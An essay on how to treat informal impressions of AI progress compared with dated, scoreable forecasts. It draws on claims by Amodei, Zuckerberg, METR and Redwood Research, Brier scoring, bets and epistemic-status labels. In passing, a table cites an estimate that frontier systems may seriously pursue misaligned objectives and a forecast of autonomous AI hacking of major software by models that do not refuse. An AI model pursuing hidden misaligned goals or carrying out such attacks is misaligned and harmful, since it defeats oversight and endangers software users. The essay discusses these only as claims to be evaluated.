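# Informal impressions of AI progress: what they are worth and how to communicate them

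## What separates an impression from a forecast

People who build artificial intelligence or follow it closely often remark on how fast it is moving. Most of these remarks are impressions, which are loosely held judgements about AI progress with no date, measure or probability that others could use to check them. A forecast is a claim about a future or unknown fact, with a date, a probability and a stated way to decide whether it came true. Company executives base plans on both.

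Two public impressions from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked the AI industry to slow down, partly because AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, attributed the change mainly to AI's growing ability to build its own successors. Ten weeks earlier, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told his staff that the development of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, had not "really accelerated in the way that we expected" over "at least the last four months". Paul and Rozen, in *Exclusive-Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*, quoted him from a recording of the meeting.

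Both men can be right. Amodei compared the current pace with the earlier pace, while Zuckerberg compared it with what Meta's executives had hoped for in January and February, when they were, in his words, "super optimistic" about tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code. (The stakes were high for Meta, which in May laid off about a tenth of its workforce and moved roughly 7,000 people to AI teams.) If agents had improved at twice their old rate while Meta planned on four times, progress would have been both "drastically faster" and "slower than expected". The two men were also describing periods that barely overlap, since Zuckerberg's four months ran from about March to the start of July, roughly when Amodei's "summer" begins.

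They may also have been judging different systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used internal data from Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and concluded that progress at the company had sped up. But according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the speed-up came from unreleased models that finished training between July and October, so nobody at Meta could have tried them by 2 July. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) granted that anyone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

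Amodei gave a rough starting point and a cause, and Zuckerberg gave a time window and a loose baseline, his own earlier expectation. But neither named a quantity that others could measure, said how much faster or slower it had moved, or set a date for checking. It is hard to think of a later finding that would oblige either of them to withdraw his statement.

A survey question from the same year has a quite different form. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the eighth wave of a recurring survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions). In one question, the institute asked about the best 80% time horizon that an AI system would reach on METR's benchmark by the end of 2026.

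A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the system runs for two hours. In December 2025, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success but only 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, prefers the stricter figure because a 50% chance on a six-hour task is nearly useless in practice. If a job requires three such tasks and the failures are independent, all three succeed one time in eight.

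The survey question specifies the quantity, the deadline and the organisation whose published numbers will be used to check the answers. A panelist only has to add a number or a probability. Answers in this form can still be inaccurate.

### Measure, date, probability, judge, evidence

"AI progress" can refer to many quantities, and they do not move together. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, lists best guesses about the state of AI at the start of April. One was that AI tools had made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as productive as if they worked 1.6 times as fast. Another was that the tools had sped up AI progress as a whole by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2. The second figure is lower because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms (researchers also need computing power for experiments),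 and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress.

The 1.6 is an estimate of uplift, meaning how much AI tools raise a person's output, but uplift has two common meanings. One is how much longer engineers' present work would take without AI, which Redwood guesses might be 3 to 20 times. The other is how much faster engineers would have to work to be willing to give up the tools, and here the estimate is 1.6 times. The first figure is higher because people have shifted towards tasks where AI helps most, including low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped and tasks they lacked the skill to do. It measures time saved on this new mix of work, while the second reflects the work's value. Two engineers could therefore describe the same week as a tenfold speed-up or a 50% one, depending on which meaning they had in mind.

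Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, ran a similar calculation in the other direction. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic. She started from a doubling of overall progress and asked how much AI must be speeding up the researchers:

- If computing power for training grows no faster than before, algorithms have to carry the whole doubling, so they must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast.
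- If labour and experimental computing power matter about equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. The uplift to labour must then be the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
- Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so holding the faster pace for several months takes more still, maybe 10 times.

She calls the last figure very uncertain. She pictures it as a researcher who lives through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth much more than a team of ten. So "twice as fast" and "ten times as fast" can both be fair descriptions of the same company in the same month, as long as the speaker says which quantity they mean.

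A claim that progress has sped up compares two periods, the one in which it sped up and an earlier one that serves as the baseline. METR's finding, as The Indian Express quoted it, specifies a measure and a starting date. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Amodei could have made a claim about this specific, but didn't. The finding supports him on the acceleration but not on its start, since October 2025 is well before the summer of 2026. Accounts of the finding also differ on the baseline, which affects the ratio. Cotra gives it as the preceding twelve months, and thezvi as March 2024 to October 2025. In his next essay that autumn, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei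 wrote that "now everything is happening faster", again without giving a rate.

A dated claim about the future of AI is usually a timeline, which is a person's estimate of when AI will reach some milestone, given as a date or as probabilities spread over dates. A timeline is only as clear as its milestone. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Unlike "AGI soon", this milestone is specific enough that readers can at least argue about whether it has been reached.

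If people state probabilities, we can check their judgment over many claims, which we can't do if they only write "drastically" or "could". Someone who gives an event a 60% chance isn't refuted when it fails to happen, but if they make a hundred such claims, about sixty should come true. This match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen is called calibration. Kirgis describes work with colleagues at Princeton in which they asked AI models to rate their own confidence after each attempt at a task. GPT-5.4 would report 25% confidence when its success rate was 75%, so it was badly underconfident.

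Somebody also has to decide whether a forecast came true. Forecasters call the rules for judging this, fixed in advance, resolution criteria. Anthropic's safety policy comes close to having such criteria for the word "dramatic". As Cotra reads the policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress once the company observes or expects capabilities to advance twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra compared the policy with METR's report and thought the company had already crossed it. The written rule narrowed the disagreement to whether Anthropic had met the threshold, but there was no agreed judge to settle it.

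A careful question-writer also plans for the possibility that the measure might stop being useful before the deadline. Redwood Research thought in April that METR's older 50% horizon had mostly saturated, meaning that the best systems scored too high for reliable readings, and that the 80% version increasingly reflected niche tasks.

A forecast does not need to come with evidence, because a number with a date can be scored, and its author's record will show in time whether to listen. An impression can't be scored, so readers have only the reasons and the author's standing to go on. Kirgis's essay is an informal update, meaning a published report that someone's impressions have changed, usually with reasons but without a full set of scoreable forecasts. He wrote in March that AI's ability to influence the world had "sped up dramatically", even if progress on certain benchmarks had not. In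 support he cited, among other things, a test of common-sense reasoning on which models had gone from about half the human score to roughly level in a year and a half. Against it he cited persistent rates of made-up answers and poor consistency when a model repeats the same task. No one can score his verdict, but readers can weigh each reason. METR's verdict, by contrast, has a number and an error bar, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster.

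### Claims that fall in between

Few published claims have all of these features or none of them.

| Kind of claim | Example | What others could check | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague claim with a date | Zuckerberg, July 2026: Meta will see more significant benefits from its AI investments within three to six months | The window, which closes at the start of January 2027 | What counts as a significant benefit; a probability |
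| Possibility with a date | Amodei, September 2026: in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a botnet | The window, which closes in September 2027 | A test of capability short of an actual attack; a probability |
| Number without resolution criteria | Redwood Research, April 2026: roughly 8% that some of the best current systems seriously pursue a strongly misaligned objective | The probability and an outline of the event | A deadline; a rule for what counts as "seriously" |
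| Company target | OpenAI: a model that does AI research by March 2028 | The month | A probability; a judge other than OpenAI |
| Guess about the present | Redwood Research: a 1.6-fold engineering speed-up at OpenAI and Anthropic as of April 2026 | The quantity, the month and the companies | Access to the companies' data; a probability |
| Near-forecast | Redwood Research: 60% that within six months an AI could break into one of ten major consumer programs unaided | The probability, the deadline and the budget | Someone to run the test |

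A company target is less of a forecast than it looks. A company can announce a goal it privately expects to miss, because the date is meant to organise work and impress investors. If the company also defines the goal, it can declare success when it likes. Amodei's botnet claim is hard to check because "could be capable" may be true even in a year when no botnet appears, and he was writing to get people to prevent one.

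The 60% claim comes closest to a proper forecast. Redwood Research specified a fully autonomous attack on software of the order of Chrome or iMessage, with $1 million of computing per target, by a model that does not refuse such requests and that nobody has yet used to patch the program. It raised the probability to 80% for an attack on the January 2026 release of the same software, with the AI cut off from the internet. Most of the difference comes from doubt about how fast defenders will patch, which a remark that AI hacking is getting scary would not have conveyed. Still, to settle the question, somebody has to spend the money and get hold of a model without its safeguards.

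### Impressions of the present

The guess about the 1.6-fold speed-up concerns something that had already happened when Redwood Research published it. Redwood described the whole post as a "scenario forecast, but for the present". Such a forecast can make sense in AI because the most capable systems often spend months inside a company before release, and the company's records of how much its staff gain from them are confidential. In Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that outsiders have trouble getting a strong sense of how fast research is going because most of it happens inside the leading laboratories. The information companies publish may not be enough to correct this. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report of August with non-public data and judged that the public version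 "overall understates the level of acceleration".

Insiders don't know the answer either. McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". METR's researchers had about eleven weeks of internal data and interviews with staff, and they still disagreed among themselves. They also warned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, the kind a computer can grade. So an employee's sense that everything has sped up is an impression of the present, much like an outsider's, though the employee has seen more.

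Forecasts can also be about the present. Anyone can put a probability on what a company's unpublished figures show and wait for an audit or a leak. Even a number without a probability helps. thezvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while METR's estimate was about 2. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, since METR's includes causes other than AI. But Greenblatt had written down a range, so when METR's estimate came out, people could see roughly how far it exceeded what he had expected.

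## The view that claims about AI progress should be dated and scored

Some forecasters think that everyone who makes public claims about AI progress should do what Greenblatt did and more: give a date, a measure and a probability, and let others score the claims. In their view, people who publish impressions are making claims that can't be shown to be wrong, usually without meaning to.

Sherman Kent (1964) made this argument to his fellow CIA analysts long before today's AI, in *Words of Estimative Probability*. In March 1951 the agency's estimators told the US government that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". When the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds he had in mind, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the chairman, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked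 the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, and their figures ran from 20% to 80%.

No attack came in 1951, but this did not show that the estimate was wrong, because a "serious possibility" is consistent with either outcome. Kent suspected that analysts liked this kind of phrase because it seems to have a definite meaning yet "absolves us completely of the responsibility". He proposed five fixed bands, so that "probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" about 93%, give or take 6. Some colleagues laughed at the idea. Others, whom he called the poets, thought that prose about human affairs could convey only a general sense, and that many readers would miss a more exact meaning anyway. A companion survey by Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found that people agreed on "probable" but disagreed widely about much else. The agency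 did not make Kent's bands a rule in his time.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring political experts' predictions, made the same complaint about public commentators. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner give the example of a 2010 open letter in which a group of economists and investors warned that the US central bank's bond-buying risked "currency debasement and inflation". Inflation stayed low, but when reporters went back to the signatories four years later, those who answered stood by the letter. They had named no rate of inflation and no date, so nothing in the wording obliged them to retract it.

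### Why an undated claim teaches nobody anything

Suppose someone writes that AI is advancing dramatically and could soon transform science. No outcome would show that this was wrong, even after ten years without much change, because "soon" sets no date and "could" only asserts a possibility. The author therefore gets no feedback from the claim. Weather forecasters are good at stating probabilities partly because they find out every day whether it rained. Without such feedback, a commentator on AI can expect developments two years too early every time and not notice.

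Readers also lose a way to judge whom to believe next year. The obvious guide is who did well this year, but readers can't compare two authors whose claims both fit whatever happened.

Once people know how something turned out, they also tend to remember having expected it, and a vague sentence gives them no reason to doubt the memory. An author who wrote "dramatically" can sincerely recall meaning roughly what later occurred.

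Feedback is the weakest part of this argument when it comes to AI, because someone who makes a forecast about 2033 gets only one result from it, and not until 2033. The forecaster Nuño Sempere adds in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that habits learned on short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones. For example, "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for the next three months but may be a bad one for the next ten years. The points about readers and hindsight still hold for distant dates.

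Forecasters use the clairvoyance test to check whether a question is clear enough to score. A question passes if an imagined observer who knows everything that has happened and will happen could answer it without asking what the author meant. "Will METR publish, by 31 December 2026, an 80% time horizon of four hours or more for any AI system?" passes. "Will AI progress speed up dramatically?" fails, because the observer would know every benchmark result and line of code but would still have to ask which of them count.

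### How to score a probability

The usual method is the Brier score. Write the forecast as a number *p* between 0 and 1, and the outcome *o* as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The penalty is (*p* − *o*)², and the score is the average penalty over all the forecasts, so lower is better. Suppose someone gives three events chances of 90%, 70% and 20%, and only the first happens:

- The 90% forecast costs (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.
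- The 70% forecast costs (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.
- The 20% forecast costs (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04.

The average is 0.54 / 3 = 0.18. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is worse, but three questions are far too few to show that this forecaster has skill.

Squaring the error also means that people minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes that an event has probability *q* but states *p* should expect a penalty of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term doesn't depend on what they state, and the first is zero only when they state what they believe. A person who believes 70% and says so expects a penalty of 0.21, but if they say 100% to sound sure, they should expect 0.30. Whether people can tell 65% from 70% is a separate, empirical question.

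On Yugoslavia, Kent's 65% would have earned a penalty of 0.42, and his most relaxed colleague's 20% would have earned 0.04. Because both men approved the same wording, readers could not see this tenfold difference.

Scores are comparable only when people answer the same questions, since anyone can look good by forecasting easy things. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus solve this by having many people enter probabilities on the same written questions. But scores are a poor guide to who is right about rare events. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance of a great catastrophe, and notes that people who say 2% will have a worse record than people who say roughly 0% until the catastrophe arrives. If 2% is the yearly chance, the problem is worse than he suggests, because the accurate forecaster can be barely ahead even after the catastrophe. After 49 years without one and one year with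 one, the forecaster who said 2% every year has a total squared-error penalty of 0.98, against 1.00 for the one who always said zero.

### Amodei and 90% of the code

One well-known claim about AI progress had a date and a number but no resolution criteria. Discussing programming jobs at a Council on Foreign Relations event on 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the world was not far from one "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He said that in twelve months "we may be in a world where" AI was writing "essentially all of the code", though human programmers would still decide what to build and whether a design was secure.

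The statement changed as others repeated it. Within days, Fortune (2025) reported it as AI writing 90% of "all the code produced", and Entrepreneur replaced the "may" in his twelve-month claim with "will". The following January, Fortune (2026) gave the window as six to nine months.

The window closed on 10 September 2025. Whether the prediction had come true by then depends on whose code Amodei meant, and whether "writing" covers all the code an AI generates or only the lines that engineers merge into their shared code. A little over seven months after the event, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined the possible readings, using public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic staff.

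| Reading of "90 percent of the code" | Evidence | True by September 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| All code, everywhere | Fortune, January 2026: about 20% to 40% in most other businesses | No |
| Lines merged at Anthropic, company average | Redwood Research, about October 2025: more like 50% | Almost certainly not |
| Lines merged by some teams at Anthropic | Redwood Research: around 90%, on a minority of teams | Probably |
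| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Redwood Research: probably closer to 90% than 50%, but hard to measure | Perhaps |

Amodei moved between these readings. In September he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. Later he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of its customers. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei answered that it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly". In early 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that it had happened "at least at some places". By then the claim was about "lines of code", and he complained that people had taken him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer engineers. He may have meant the same thing all along, but his original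 wording is too ambiguous to tell.

Other insiders were no more careful. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code across Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, based on measurement. According to a footnote, the leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only lines merged to production. The footnote also describes the measured figure as conservative, because the company can't trace every line to its author and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. So fourteen months after Amodei spoke, and eight months after his window closed, the measured share may still have been below 90%, as most engineers would read the claim.

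Redwood Research tried to score his prediction anyway. It read "three to six months" as a median of about four and a half months, which it took to imply roughly a 65% chance within six. If the claim is judged by the company average, it did not come true in that time, and the Brier penalty is 0.42. Redwood also guessed that its own probabilities would have beaten his by a little over one bit, meaning that they would have given what happened slightly more than twice the probability his did. But it had not published those probabilities beforehand, so its own score is also a reconstruction. It did publish its new estimate, that a reasonable version of the claim would take 9 to 15 months to come true.

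I would not expect a chief executive to speak in resolution criteria on a stage.

A one-sentence written follow-up could have given a 65% probability that by 10 September 2025 Claude would write at least 90% of the lines merged into Anthropic's production code over the previous month, by the company's own count. Redwood's author worried that criticism like this would instead teach executives to make no specific predictions, and promised to make a point of praising those who make meaningful short-term ones. This is a difficulty for people who want to score predictions, because Amodei took more criticism for a claim with a number in it than he would have for saying that AI was about to change programming.

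### Bets

A bet between two people on a single question imposes much of the same discipline. In 2025 Cole Wyeth, who studies mathematical models of intelligent agents, suspected that much of the recent progress in language models was an illusion created by training too closely to benchmarks. He expected this to show in METR's measurements before time horizons reached 8 hours. He made a bet, to be settled by METR's benchmark, with Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting very rapid progress. METR then scored Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Wyeth conceded publicly. He had thought for a couple of months that he would lose, but he wrote that the number still surprised him and that he now thought very short timelines more likely than not. He was also changing his research plans.

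Wyeth's suspicion of hype had been an informal impression. The bet set a point at which he would have to admit that his view was in trouble, and he did. The outcome didn't prove that Kokotajlo's larger picture is right, and Wyeth said this metric wasn't his only reason for changing his mind. The metric also has problems. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes the jump in METR's horizons at the start of 2026 as based on an unreliable measurement.

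In a bet, the opponent also has a reason to look for loopholes. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms of a wager agreed in August between a group including the philosopher William MacAskill and another including the economist Benjamin Moll. They worked out most of the terms in two days of posts on X. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak, counting only peaks at least a year old. Moll added the comparison with the peak so that a rebound from a deep recession wouldn't count. MacAskill added that "per person" means per human, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population. The terms also cover which data series to use and what to do if growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, and a neutral arbiter will settle any remaining dispute.

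MacAskill's side risks $60,000 to win $240,000, so it breaks even if explosive growth has a 20% chance of happening. That figure isn't either side's actual estimate, but MacAskill's side should think explosive growth is likelier than 20%, and Moll's side less likely. Even this is only approximate because, as Sempere points out, a reward is worth less in a world that has become unimaginably rich. Someone who gave explosive growth a 25% chance might therefore reasonably refuse the bet.

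### When the clean question is the wrong one

The main objection to dating and scoring claims is that the questions with clear answers are often not the ones people care about. Sempere's collaborator Misha Yagudin could recall at least five different definitions of "human-level AGI" in use. One question in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress was how many papers on language processing researchers would post online by 2030. Somebody can count those papers, but the total hardly bears on any decision. Whether AI will permanently disempower humanity matters a great deal, but nobody will be able to resolve that question until it is too late to use the answer.

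The dispute about code has the same weakness. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the company's code, Anthropic's engineers would get less than twice as much done, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. Amodei himself told Patel that the share of lines was "a very weak criterion". A perfectly worded version of his prediction would have settled whether he was right, but people would have remained almost as unsure about how much AI was doing.

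Clean measures can also stop distinguishing between high results, as METR's 50% time horizon did. Manifold, a site where people trade on predictions with play money, had a question titled *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*. It had precise bands, and in October 2025 traders put 13% on 16 to 24 hours and 9% on 24 hours or more. METR then reported only "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which fits both bands. The question's author had partly anticipated this, writing that the question might resolve as not applicable if METR changed its benchmark too much to allow a comparison. In an informal poll on a similar question, METR's own staff gave only about a 60% chance that it would resolve at all.

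Forecasters reply that several partial questions can bracket a vague one. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu did this with "short timelines". According to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, they offered an even-odds bet that no more than one of a list of events would occur by the start of 2026. The list included an AI scoring above 80% on every subject of a broad multiple-choice exam and a single training run on hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent. No single item means that human-level AI is near, but someone who expects it soon should expect several of them, and someone who doesn't should be surprised if they all occur. In *Future Indices*, which Sempere recommends, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology similarly proposes combining overlapping questions into one index.

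In his conversation with Patel, Amodei described a series of steps that could make up such a bracket. First, AI writes 90% of the lines of code, then all of them. Next, it does 90% of the whole job, including testing and writing memos, then everything the job involves today. Finally, demand for software engineers falls by 90%. If he put a date and a probability on each step, readers could see what he expects and how far apart he thinks the steps are, and would no longer mistake the first for the last.

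This takes more work, and somebody still has to decide how to combine the answers. Under Barnett and Besiroglu's rule, they would lose the bet if any two events on the list happened, even if both were exam scores and nothing else had changed. A bracket also doesn't help much with "disempowering humanity", where even the partial questions are unclear. For cases like this, Kent wanted analysts to keep the bare word "possible", with no "serious" or "distinct" in front of it, so that readers would at least plan for important events whose odds the analysts couldn't estimate.

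## The view that impressions are worth publishing if they are labelled

Kent let his analysts write a bare "possible" when they couldn't estimate the odds. Many people who write about AI online would go much further. They think someone who has learned something useful about AI progress should publish it even if they can't turn it into a forecast, as long as they say how sure they are and why.

Their main argument is that some people with useful observations would otherwise stay silent. Imagine an engineer at an AI company who notices that, over the past month, she has stopped checking the code a new model writes for small tasks. Few outsiders know this. Turning it into a forecast would be slow, since MacAskill and Moll spent two days on most of the terms for a single question. If she may publish only forecasts, she'll probably publish nothing. Readers will then hear mainly from people who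 enjoy writing forecasts, who haven't necessarily seen the most.

Devon Zuegel explains in *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing* (2018) why she left an essay unpublished for years. The essay was about Singapore and claimed that totalitarian government might make sense on a very small scale. She thought it was well researched, but she could argue the opposite just as well. When a friend asked about it, she was happy to discuss the idea, because in conversation she could say how little she trusted it. She then realised that she could say the same thing on her blog.

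She had in mind an epistemic status, a short note, usually at the top of a text, in which the author says how confident they are and on what basis. The engineer could write that she is describing one month on one team and doesn't know whether other teams had the same experience. Nobody could score her report, but she would tell readers what she saw without claiming that all of AI research had sped up.

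### How the labels developed

The practice goes back at least to muflax's *Epistemic State* (2011). The pseudonymous blogger didn't want to delete old texts after a change of mind but worried that visitors would take them for current views, so each page carried a marker, such as "believed". That worry is still a good reason to label impressions of AI, since a remark about what models can't do may be out of date within months and stay online for years.

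Gwern, another pseudonymous writer, adopted the idea with a fixed scale of eight terms, running from "certain" through "possible" to "impossible". The site's *About This Website* page defines these and its other labels. The scale draws on a list of estimative words from intelligence analysis and resembles Kent's bands. A label also lets an author write plainly. Gwern's *Manual of Style* recommends a terse "classic style", which is hard to keep up if every sentence has to be hedged.

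Scott Alexander opened many posts on his blog Slate Star Codex with a free-text "epistemic status", and by the end of 2016 such notes were common on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. But two authors may mean different things by "fairly confident", which is the problem Kent found with "serious possibility". A LessWrong post, *Epistemic Effort*, suggested that authors instead list what they had done to check their claim. The options ran from idle musing, through five minutes of serious thought with a timer, to a literature review or a randomised trial. These labels are less ambiguous because readers know roughly what something like a literature review is.

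The post's author tried the method on the post itself. The author had planned to write two quick paragraphs, but spent five minutes looking for flaws and found several. One was that people might test an idea on a couple of friends and call it a randomised trial. So having to describe their checking can lead authors to check more, at least if they take it seriously.

Effort is an imperfect guide to quality, though. One commenter pointed out that five minutes of the economist Robin Hanson's thinking about economics would probably be worth more than five hours of an average student's. Readers also need to know what the author's view rests on. Luke Muehlhauser (2017), in a guide to "reasoning transparency" for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, advised authors to indicate throughout a document which considerations matter most to their conclusions, how confident they are in each major claim, and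 what support they have for it.

An explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Epistemic status*, adds that authors should disclose possible biases, their qualifications and who gave them feedback. It also says they should state what actually convinced them if the text might suggest something else. This matters for writing about AI because an author may cite benchmark results in support of a view they formed by using a coding agent for a weekend. If the benchmarks later turn out to be flawed, the author won't reconsider the view, although readers will expect them to.

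### Resilience

The resilience of a stated probability is how little its author expects it to change with more thought or evidence. Someone who says that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads won't change their mind after an hour's research, but someone who says 50% when asked whether a shop in an unfamiliar town is open may be at nearly 0% or 100% after a minute online.

Authors can give a number without seeming to know more than they do if they also state its resilience, meaning how much they expect it to change with more work. Many people avoid writing "12%" because it sounds like a measurement, and write "fairly unlikely" instead, which readers may take to mean anything from 5% to 35%. An author could write "12%, but I'd expect to move about 6 points if I spent an afternoon on it".

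An author with an impression about AI could report any of four things:

| What the author reports | Example | What readers still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | "Fairly sure that AI research has sped up this year" | How sure "fairly sure" is, and why |
| Effort | "Wrote this in an hour and checked no figures" | Whether the author's quick judgements are any good |
| Basis | "I use coding agents daily but have seen no unreleased models" | How strongly the author holds the view |
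| Resilience | "70%, but a day's reading could move me 15 points" | What the 70% rests on |

### Independent impressions

Readers also need to know how much of a belief came from other people. According to the EA Forum's *Independent impression*, Rolf Nelson, a commenter on the group blog about reasoning Overcoming Bias, complained that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before they took other people's opinions into account. Hal Finney (2008), in *Naming beliefs*, thought this kind of belief was arguably the more helpful one to know, and asked readers for a name. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also wrote for the blog, suggested "independent impression". Few people used the term until about 2017, when several writers revived the distinction, some under other names.

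Someone's independent impression is what they would believe if they gave no weight to the mere fact that others disagree, though they may still use other people's reasons. Their all-things-considered belief also takes that disagreement into account. Suppose the engineer's own experience suggests a 30% chance that AI research has sped up sharply across the industry, but most colleagues she respects think it has. She might end up at 60%. She should use the 60% to make decisions, because her colleagues probably know things she doesn't. But if she reports only the 60%, other people will learn little about what she has seen, and may mistake her colleagues' opinion for her own evidence.

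This can go wrong. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal each start with a 20% probability that AI research has sped up sharply, or odds of 1 to 4. Ana then sees something at work that is four times as likely if research has sped up as if it hasn't. She multiplies her odds by this likelihood ratio of 4 and gets 1 to 1, or 50%. Ben and Cal see no new evidence.

- Ben hears Ana's 50%, trusts her and adopts it.
- Cal hears 50% from both of them and assumes that each has separate evidence. He multiplies his odds by 4 twice, giving 4 to 1, or 80%.
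- Ana hears Cal's 80% and assumes that he has evidence of his own. It would have had to multiply his starting odds by 16, so she multiplies her own odds by 16 as well. She reaches 16 to 1, or about 94%.

The three of them still have only Ana's one observation, which justifies 50%. If they had all reported independent impressions, Ben and Cal would have said 20%. All three could then have combined likelihood ratios of 4, 1 and 1 and stopped at 50%.

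People can also make the opposite mistake of averaging opinions that rest on separate evidence. *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs*, another Overcoming Bias post, gives an example in which Jane and James each flip the same coin five times. Both initially think there is a 20% chance that the coin is biased to land heads 75% of the time. Jane gets five heads and raises her estimate to 65%. James gets four heads and a tail, and raises his to 39%. The average is 52%, but the ten flips together imply 83%. Jane's flips are about 7.6 times as likely with a biased coin as with a fair one, and James's about 2.5 times. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 4 by both ratios gives nearly 5 to 1, or 83%.

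When two insiders both report that AI progress has sped up, a reader needs to know whether they based their reports on different evidence. If they did, the reader can reasonably be more confident than either of them, but if one copied the other, the second report should add nothing.

The label can't fully solve this problem, because two people may form independent impressions by trying the same model or reading the same METR report. Their evidence then overlaps even though neither has deferred to the other. In 2009 Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk proposed a stricter category for impressions based only on evidence people had verified themselves. Hanson replied that evidence can be more or less indirect, and asked whether something he had recently looked up in an encyclopedia would count. Most of what outsiders know about AI companies is at least that indirect. An author can avoid the difficulty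 by naming the evidence, as Jane and James could have done by telling each other the results of their flips.

### What "my sense is" commits a speaker to

Writers also hedge inside sentences, with phrases such as "my sense is" and "I'd guess". Many philosophers of language hold that people who assert something without a hedge present themselves as knowing it. This would explain why "AI research has sped up, but I don't know whether it has" sounds absurd, and why "How do you know?" is a fair reply to an unhedged statement.

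Someone who says "My sense is that AI research has sped up" implies that they lean towards believing it, even though they don't claim to know it. So they can't comfortably add "though I don't think it has". A listener can still ask what gave them that sense, and "nothing in particular" would be a poor answer.

Predictions are a little different, because few people expect a speaker to know the future. Someone who says "AI will write most of our code by June" should have good grounds to expect it, and if it hasn't happened by June, they were wrong. If they had said "My sense is that AI will write most of our code by June", they could truthfully reply that this was their sense at the time. But people listen to a colleague's sense of where AI is going in order to learn about AI, and the colleague's guess about AI was wrong. A speaker who hedges needs less evidence to make a prediction, but they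 should still admit the error afterwards.

### Greenblatt's picture of the present

*My picture of the present in AI* is Greenblatt's list of guesses, which Redwood Research published in April 2026. It is a good test of how much labelling helps, because it is long and mostly concerns facts that companies keep private.

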